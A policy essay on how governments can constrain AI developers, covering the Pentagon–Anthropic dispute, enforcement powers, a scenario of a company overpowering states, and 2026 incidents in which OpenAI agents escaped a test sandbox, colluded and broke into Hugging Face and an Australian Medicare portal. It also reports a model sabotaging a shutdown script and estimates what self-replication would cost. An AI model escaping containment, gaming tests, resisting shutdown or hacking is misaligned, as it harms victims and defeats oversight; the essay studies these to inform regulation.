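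On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

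Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the ban stands, but it applies only to Pentagon work, so other federal agencies may still use Claude.

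### Obedience without a rule

Anthropic uses more than a hundred times the computing power of the government's Lux machine, but this made no difference to its choices in June. The government could act against its bank accounts and managers, and Anthropic could carry out the order without building or retraining anything. The Pentagon had less success because it acted as a customer. It could end a contract and shut Anthropic out of related work, and Anthropic accepted that loss rather than drop its two restrictions. The June case is therefore good evidence that a home state can quickly stop a developer from offering a model, but much weaker evidence that it can make a developer build something the developer objects to.

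Host states gained nothing from the order. Companies and public bodies around the world lost Fable because of a decision their governments had no say in. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A host state that wanted the model back had to ask the US government or wait. The approvals of 26 June went to American organisations, and even after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

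The order also gave other developers no rule to follow. Nobody outside the government knows how serious a jailbreak must be before officials act. On the day Lutnick partly relented towards Anthropic, OpenAI said it was limiting its newest model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without a formal order.

At the July hearing, lawmakers of both parties were uneasy about this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to individual companies. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model that bypasses the executive order's scheme, so a developer may reasonably doubt that the scheme is voluntary.

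The government also kept the scheme's terms confidential. In September advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). It is hard to see why the procedure for reviewing a model should be secret, though secrecy can be sensible for a document that describes how to bypass a safeguard.

Bargaining does have advantages. Officials could act three days after the launch and reopen access as soon as they were satisfied, without waiting for a court or a new regulation. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation means more national security. But a company can't prepare for demands it has not seen. A government that negotiates with one developer at a time can also favour its friends, or ease off when a developer makes a concession on an unrelated matter.

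The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took the same approach. Trump signed it on 29 September with six technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A company that breaks its promises faces no fine, though it may fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

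### What Congress may do

A statute could define the government's power more clearly and give the companies a fairer procedure. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take control in January.

House Democrats can start with investigations, which don't need the president's signature. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that their committee leaders have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they can back such requests with subpoenas. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects them to question the Commerce and Defense departments as well as the companies.

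New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the administration has opposed safety mandates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have support in both parties. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Other Democrats want to require developers to hold a federal charter, as banks do.

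The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns Congress against a law that would let the executive shut down any model it dislikes. The institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the government to defend each shutdown before a judge and to act only above a clear threshold of harm. It cites a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. Such a threshold would make arbitrary orders harder. But to apply it before any harm had happened, officials would have to forecast the harm, and the June dispute was about such a forecast. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two, followed by a full hearing, would cause little delay in most cases.

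### Stronger powers

If a developer defied an order like the one in June, the government could go further, though each of its stronger powers has limits.

The Defense Production Act lets the president give defence work priority and make companies accept government contracts. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The president could use the Act to claim time on a developer's chips, and in 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering provisions to make developers report large training runs. It is less clear that the Act could force a developer to remove a model's restrictions. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't supply a version of Claude that will run autonomous weapons. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

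Prosecution is a bigger threat to individuals. Someone who wilfully violates US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company can be fined $1 million per violation. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendants could argue that the order was unlawful, which would have been a serious defence in the Fable case. Asking a judge for an injunction is usually faster. If managers then disobey, the judge can jail them for contempt until they comply.

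The government can also try to control the company by holding shares or a veto. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. The same year, as a condition for approving a Japanese company's takeover of U.S. Steel, it obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. In both cases the company wanted something from the government. A developer that needs neither a grant nor approval for a foreign buyer can refuse such terms, and buying a tenth of Anthropic would cost $96.5 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Banking laws let regulators take over a failing bank and replace its managers. No comparable law exists for AI developers, but a federal charter could give regulators similar powers.

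Seizure is the most drastic step. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Congress has granted such authority in some cases. A 1948 conscription law lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses an order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces, but no court has decided whether an AI model would qualify. Congress could also pass a new law to nationalise a developer. The Constitution requires the government to pay the owners just compensation, which for Anthropic might come to almost $1 trillion.

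A government that seized a developer would get the buildings, the chips and the model weights, but it couldn't force the researchers to stay, because the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude. It could keep running the existing models with a fairly small staff, but training better ones would be much harder if the best researchers resigned. Seizure is therefore more useful for stopping a developer than for replacing it.

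### Could a developer outgrow its government?

All these powers depend on the government being stronger than the company. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that this could change. In her scenario, AI greatly speeds up AI research, so a developer only a few months ahead soon has a far more capable system than anyone else. The police and armed forces then have to rely on that company's AI, because nothing else can defend against AI of that strength. If the system is loyal to the company or its chief executive, the state has in effect given up control of its own defence. The company might also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

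Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So AI clearly does much of the labour, but it is less certain that it can replace a researcher's judgement.

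A small lead matters more when research goes faster. Suppose the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months. A developer three months ahead then has a model that can complete tasks about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as its rival's can. If AI made research ten times as fast, three months would contain 30 months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio would be about 180 (2^(30/4)).

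But researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, and experiments need chips. If half of the work is spent waiting, even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the overall speed. The ratio would then be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The result is very sensitive to this assumption, and AI might reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments. Still, no developer has most of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, even OpenAI was using only about 11% to 15% of those in operation. Rivals can also hire away the leader's staff, steal its weights or distil a model it sells. A rival three months behind should enter the same period of rapid progress three months later, so the leader may have only that long to use its advantage.

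The state does not yet depend on one developer for its defence. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it considered Claude replaceable. Mythos is a better example for Cotra, because the government soon restored access for organisations that run critical infrastructure while still negotiating over Fable. A state can reduce its dependence by buying from several developers and keeping copies of the models on its own machines. But this won't help against a company that keeps its best model to itself, because in that version of the scenario the company only has to be stronger than the state, even if the state doesn't depend on it.

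Cotra's argument also depends on the AI obeying the company. Developers can shape what a model will do, as Anthropic did with the restrictions that the Pentagon disliked. But training a model to refuse some tasks is far easier than training it to help a chief executive defy the government while hiding this from testers and most of the company's engineers. Any of those engineers could report it. The AI might also obey nobody, and then the company would be in as much danger as the state.

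The strongest objection to the idea that a developer could refuse is that its managers and researchers live within reach of the police, and its data centres need as much power as a city. Officials can arrest the managers, cut the power or gas supply, and occupy the buildings. The company could copy the model abroad, but it would need a very large number of chips there, in a country willing to defy the US government. To resist at home, the company's AI would have to disable the police and the army or deter them with weapons. Although software can spread in hours, making weapons usually requires factories, materials and tests, which are hard to hide.

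The government would probably also act long before a company became that strong. In June it acted within three days of a launch because of a bypass that the company considered minor. A commenter on Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. But in June the government had a public model to examine and apparently a tip from another company. It might have neither if a developer used a model only internally. Anthropic's promise of early access applies to models before "broad release", so it might not cover a model that the company never releases. Officials might also hesitate to shut down a company whose AI the country's hospitals and banks use every day.

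Cotra's scenario therefore requires very fast progress and a government that fails to notice or act for several months. Nothing suggests that any developer was near that position in late 2026. The argument is better read as a reason for a government to learn about internal models early, while it can still shut a developer down without much harm to the country.

### Two remedies, and a government that controls the AI

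Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe. She prefers two other measures.

She would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The government and other companies could then defend themselves with AI as good as the developer's. This conflicts with how Anthropic and the government handled Mythos, which they kept from the public because attackers could misuse it. Selling only to the government and vetted defenders would reduce that danger, though a few organisations would still hold all the most capable AI. A company could also avoid selling by setting a price nobody can pay, so the rule would need some control over prices and over how much of the service the company must supply.

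Cotra also proposes that developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and install internal controls so that a chief executive can't secretly train in a different loyalty. An outside inspector would have to check compliance with both measures, and would need access to the training process to check the second.

Many of the powers that protect a state from a company would also let a president use the company's AI against citizens. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse or leak unlawful orders, but a government whose AI does their work no longer faces that risk. Linch warns that the executive branch could come to decide which goals the models have and when companies may release them. The Pentagon has already punished a developer for refusing to lift limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses.

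The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because of restrictions the supplier builds into a model, even if the supplier means well. A developer that followed Cotra's advice and trained its AI to refuse unlawful orders could presumably lose its contracts this way if the Pentagon disagreed about what the law allows. Her second remedy would restrain the government as well as the company only if a court had to settle such disagreements before the government could punish the developer or retrain the model.

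## Acting when an AI system breaks the rules without being told to

Anthropic's managers read Lutnick's letter in June and decided to obey it. Most enforcement works this way, by changing what people at a company decide. But an AI agent can also break a rule without being told to, and an inspector may find no decision behind the breach. The breach may take only minutes and happen in a country the developer wasn't thinking about, where the authorities may never learn of it unless the developer tells them.

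Some people object that this description lets companies off too lightly. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), social scientist Hannes Cools points out that people decide to switch off safeguards, and that the agent followed its instructions. People do choose an agent's task, tools and limits, and a court can judge those choices. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen the victim in either of the two best-documented cases of 2026, so a law that depends on who intended the break-in may apply to no one.

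### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

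Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. It suspected an AI agent but didn't know whose. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July. By the time anyone outside OpenAI knew where the agents came from, the company was already containing them, so a government could have ordered it to do little more than preserve evidence.

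It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to tell any American government. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls also counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July agents' actions qualified.

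On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after secret information to help them cheat on the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

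The attack had warning signs. According to OpenAI, agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in the company's internal systems in early July. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site on 13 May, 59 days before the main attack (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but researchers think the activity went beyond what its report described. The company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

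OpenAI has since promised tighter network limits and closer monitoring. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios, and the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI for information. No authority is publicly known to have fined or charged the company over the intrusion.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did less damage, but an enforcement authority can learn more from it because the government has published many of its emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

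| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it to a government inbox. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

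OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was told at 5:26 pm that day, and the portal went offline at 6 pm. Taking it offline was almost the only thing the state could do by itself. The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day, but its call with the security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September.

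On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. His deputy said the agent's activity on three other sites looked "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

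A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations and was using about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of old records for similar incidents, at more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the search would use up the EU AI Office's initial budget in about three months. The gap in computing power between companies and states matters a great deal for this kind of work, so an authority would have to make the developer search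 its own records, then check a random sample of the results itself.

On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a review by government agencies, but didn't publish its findings. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. The third recommendation was only that the government should "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report quickly. It intends to put the safety rules to parliament in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

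### Who can stop an agent fastest

An authority that learns of an agent while it is still active could call several people. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can stop it almost at once. Anthropic took two public models offline within five hours of a government letter, and ending a single test should take far less time. But the developer has to know which run is responsible. OpenAI now monitors models during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. The monitoring helped it tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

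The operator is whoever set the agent to work, which may be a local business using a foreign model. It can end the task and withdraw the passwords it gave the agent. A local operator is also easier to reach with an order than a developer abroad, unless it left the agent running overnight with no staff on call.

A cloud company can switch off a rented server without understanding what the AI agent on it is doing. It needs the server's address, which the victim's logs may supply. Its customer checks can show who is paying for the server. This works well against a small operator with one server, but if the customer is OpenAI, the cloud company might have to cut off thousands of machines to stop one test.

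Banks and websites can block the agent's accounts, and a state that issues agent credentials can revoke them. These measures protect only the services that recognise those accounts or credentials. They would have done little in May, when the agents were using other people's accounts.

The victim can often act before any of them by disconnecting its own system. That limits the damage there, but the agent can still go elsewhere, so the authority still needs to reach the developer or operator. Requiring large developers to staff an emergency contact at all hours would cost them little, and would have saved the Australian directorate from waiting for a call.

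### Machines that nobody admits to controlling

The hardest case is an agent that has copied its own model to other machines, because switching off the developer's servers would not stop the copy. To make the copy and keep it running, the agent would have to obtain the model's weights, find chips, pay for them or steal access, and avoid removal.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy in a little over two hours. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight each. At $3 per chip-hour, the 16 chips would cost about $420,000 a year. An agent could earn or steal that much, but it would leave payments and contracts for investigators to follow. A smaller model could run on a home computer and be much harder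 to find, though it would be less capable.

The public evidence on whether models can do all this is patchy. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, divided the problem into 20 families of tasks, such as renting a server or copying weights. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model had a success rate above 50% in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running. The institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

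Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones in those tests. The July agents showed some of the abilities that a self-sustaining agent would need when they escaped from a closed environment, worked together and broke into another company's machines. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that they moved the model itself out of OpenAI, and the Australian agent did not keep its access to the portal. No frontier model is publicly known to have survived for long outside its owner's control while people tried to remove it.

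If an AI system copied itself without being told to, the authority would first trace the copy to a data centre and order the owner to disconnect it. Police have done similar work against botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by criminals. In January 2021 police in eight countries took over the servers behind the Emotet botnet and later used them to remove the malware from infected machines. A frontier model needs far better hardware than a botnet, which leaves fewer places to search. But if the data centre is in a country that won't cooperate, the authority can only block its traffic and ask other states for help.

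Removing an AI system that copies itself works only if investigators remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. For example, if each copy takes ten days to set up another and investigators remove copies after an average of seven days, each leaves 0.7 successors on average, and 100 copies shrink to about 17 after five generations. If removal takes 20 days instead, each leaves two, and 100 copies become 3,200 over the same number of generations.

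### Liability when nobody intended the harm

Criminal law often requires intent. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, accessing restricted data is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. If no employee knew what the agent was doing, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent or knowledge. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-edited news summary and so a weak source.

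The Australian review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Britain has used this approach to bribery since 2010. The prosecutor no longer has to find a guilty employee, and the trial focuses on the company's precautions. OpenAI concluded in its own report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, which would be useful evidence in such a trial. It is difficult to decide which steps are reasonable because best practice in the field changes every few months.

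Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, as the keeper of a tiger does in many countries. The victim still has to show that the agent caused the harm and identify who was operating it. In both 2026 cases, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. More often, a business runs an agent that a second company built on a third company's model. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that developers and deployers could both be liable. A legislature could let the victim claim from the operator, and let the operator recover the money from a developer whose model was at fault.

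Strict liability also works poorly when losses are very small or very large. The Medicare breach caused so little loss that paying for it wouldn't change OpenAI's behaviour, while a small operator could never pay for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, but insurers have no record from which to price the worst ones.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Only individuals can claim under it, so neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could have used it.

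### Deadlines for telling the state

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the victim. Several existing or proposed deadlines show what a duty might have changed, though none clearly covered the Medicare breach. The dates below assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

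| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' request to developers | 48 hours | 14 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | no deadline | 10 September |

Even under the shortest deadline, the report would have arrived eight weeks after the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't speed up detection, and it gives a company a reason not to look hard for breaches. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the agents' records. Lighter penalties for companies that report promptly would also help, and the Australian government is expected to offer them.

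Early reports contain mistakes. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity deals with this by requiring a short warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 and a final report after a month. The law must also specify who receives the report. If OpenAI had told only an office in California, Services Australia would still have known nothing. If the reporting threshold is too low, regulators will be overwhelmed by reports of agents that tried to get into a restricted system, failed and stopped.

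### A required means of shutdown

A law can also require developers to be able to switch a model off. California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model's training and every copy the developer controlled. A bill with the same idea, the AI Kill Switch Act, has since been introduced in Congress.

The June order showed that at least one developer can already do this for public models. Internal models need the same arrangement, because both of the 2026 breaches began in internal tests. The law should also require drills, as fire regulations do, since an untested switch may fail.

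An AI agent's off switch has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The script was on a computer the model could alter. Using a separate system to cut off the model's access to chips would avoid that weakness.

A shutdown switch helps only after someone notices the breach, and it doesn't work on stolen or downloaded copies. A developer should also be able to stop one agent, or one customer's agents, without shutting down the whole model and disrupting other users. The law should say who may order each type of shutdown.

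### Agents trained to refuse illegal acts

All these measures take effect after an agent has started to misbehave. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose preventing the misbehaviour by having developers design agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. They would also give agents legal duties but not legal rights. If laws bound only people and companies, an agent might break no law by doing something that would be a crime for a person. O'Keefe and his colleagues worry most about what they call "AI henchmen", agents that loyally commit crimes for their users, and especially about agents that do a government's work.

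The Medicare agent had no such user. It met a refusal and worked around it to finish an ordinary research task. A law-following agent would have stopped and told the user that the data was not public, which requires no subtle legal reasoning.

Developers can't yet reliably train AI systems to follow the rules. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems, on staying within its authorised scope. An agent may also misread a vague statute, or carry out one harmless-looking part of a crime that the user has divided among several agents. Training is best treated as an addition to monitoring and shutdown, because a model that obeys the law in 99.9% of a billion tasks still breaks it a million times.

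The agent also has to know whose law to follow. This hardly matters for computer break-ins, because most countries punish unauthorised access, and the United States and Australia have both joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to do so. The choice is much harder for speech, because denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, and some states punish criticism of their rulers.

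A workable rule would have every AI agent obey a short list of prohibitions that nearly all states share, such as those on violence, theft and hacking, and otherwise follow the law of the places where it acts and where its actions take effect. This would work better than requiring agents to obey every law in the world, which would let any government restrict users everywhere. A dissident in Paris, for example, couldn't get help with a leaflet that was illegal only in their home country. It would also work better than having agents follow only the law of their developer's home country, which for most models would mean applying American law to the whole world.

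Two states can make contradictory demands, as when one orders a company to hand over a customer's data and another forbids it. An AI agent should usually avoid irreversible actions and ask a person to decide, but waiting can break the law of the state that wants the data. The person will face the same conflict, which only the two governments can resolve.

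## Acting together with other states

If two governments give a company contradictory orders, they can remove the conflict by agreeing on one rule. Agreement can also strengthen most of the tools a state would otherwise use alone.

### What joining adds

States can inspect AI companies more cheaply by sharing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute spends about £66 million a year, so five states could run a body of that size for about £13 million each. Belfield suggests that national institutes could also specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing whether they help people make biological weapons. Developers would benefit too, because they wouldn't have to give the same access and answers to a dozen governments.

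The British and American institutes already run some tests together. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, they published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Any government can use such a result to decide where to allow a model. But a regulator that wants to rely on another state's test in court may need to see the confidential evidence behind it, so members would have to agree in advance to share it.

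Members can also collect each other's fines. A 2005 EU law obliges member states to do this for many fines of €70 or more. The collecting state keeps the money unless the two states agree otherwise, which gives it a reason to collect. No comparable arrangement covers most of the world. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, for example, excludes administrative matters. Mutual collection also requires the company to own something in at least one member state. Four European countries fined Clearview, and adding more countries would not have helped unless the company had assets in one of them.

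A wider agreement also leaves a developer fewer places to move to. A financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranks the United States second among ten countries as a site for a data centre. If a new rule delayed American projects by a year, the country would fall to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If those four adopted the same rule with the same delay, a developer would have little reason to move to any of them. It could still look for a state outside the agreement, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven.

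### When leaving stops paying

The threat to close a market gains the most when more states join in. The developer in the earlier comply-or-leave calculation makes $25 billion a year before training costs. Suppose five host states each provide 4% of that, or $1 billion, and all adopt a rule on how the company trains its models. Complying would cut its worldwide profit by 14%, or $3.5 billion.

| States that adopt the rule | Yearly loss from leaving them | Yearly cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
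|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | Leave |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | Leave |
| 3 | $3 billion | $3.5 billion | Leave |
| 4 | $4 billion | $3.5 billion | Comply |
| 5 | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | Comply |

Leaving stops paying when the fourth state joins. More generally, if a rule cuts worldwide profit by a share *x* and the members together provide a share *s* of that profit, the developer should comply when:

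*x* < *s*

Together, the five states can therefore impose a rule that costs the developer up to 20% of its profit. Joining adds nothing for a rule that costs very little, such as a warning label, because each state could already impose it alone.

The developer could also build a separate model for the group. If that costs $2 billion a year, it isn't worth doing for one state, but for all five it is cheaper than leaving or changing the model everywhere. The members would then get a model that follows their rule, while people elsewhere would use one that doesn't. That is good enough for a rule about how a chatbot treats children, but much less useful against hacking, because an agent running in a non-member state can still break into a member's computers.

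### Why a member might defect

Suppose each of the five states values the rule at $400 million a year, mainly because it prevents accidents. The developer offers a data centre, worth $300 million a year to the state that gets it, to any state that drops the rule. Four states are enough in this example, so a state that leaves still gets the safer model as long as the other four keep the rule.

| Other states that keep the rule | Gain from keeping it | Gain from dropping it |
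|---|---|---|
| 4 | $400 million | $700 million |
| 3 | $400 million | $300 million |
| 2 or fewer | None, and residents lose the service | $300 million |

Each state would prefer to be the only one that leaves. If two leave at once, the developer can abandon the other three, and the rule then binds nobody.

The offer is also risky for the developer. If it paid $300 million a year to each of two states and then left the other three, it would lose $3.6 billion, slightly more than it would lose by complying. The offer makes sense if the developer expects the other three to give in, or if a data centre costs it less than the host gains. The second is often true because the developer needs data centres somewhere. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Emirates' advantage over the United States is only 3.5% of a data centre's lifetime value, or about $350 million for a $10 billion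 centre. A developer can reward a country with a large investment at little cost to itself, provided the country can build nearly as fast as elsewhere.

Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, shows how strong this incentive can be. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and the Irish government fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. Ireland's data protection regulator proposed a fine of no more than €50 million for WhatsApp. Other European regulators objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for AI models because only the Commission can enforce the rules on them.

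A developer's home government can also offer rewards or make threats. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of their partnership with the United States. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

States can protect themselves while a coalition is forming by agreeing that the rule takes effect only when enough of them have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before it could take effect. Such a clause does not stop a state from leaving later. To keep its members, the coalition has to give them a benefit that they would lose by leaving, and in the example this benefit would have to be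 worth more than $300 million a year.

### Four designs

Proposals for international AI governance differ in what they would withhold from non-member states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose withholding access to members' markets. Belfield would withhold chips. García-Herrero and Dutta would rely mainly on shared computing power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues on preferential treatment for members.

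| Design | What a state outside the group loses | Who must join |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues: certified jurisdictions | Exports of AI-related goods to members, and possibly chip imports | Several large importing economies, plus chip suppliers if members also withhold chips |
| Belfield: domestic rules, an inspection agency and a chip treaty | Imports of advanced chips | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
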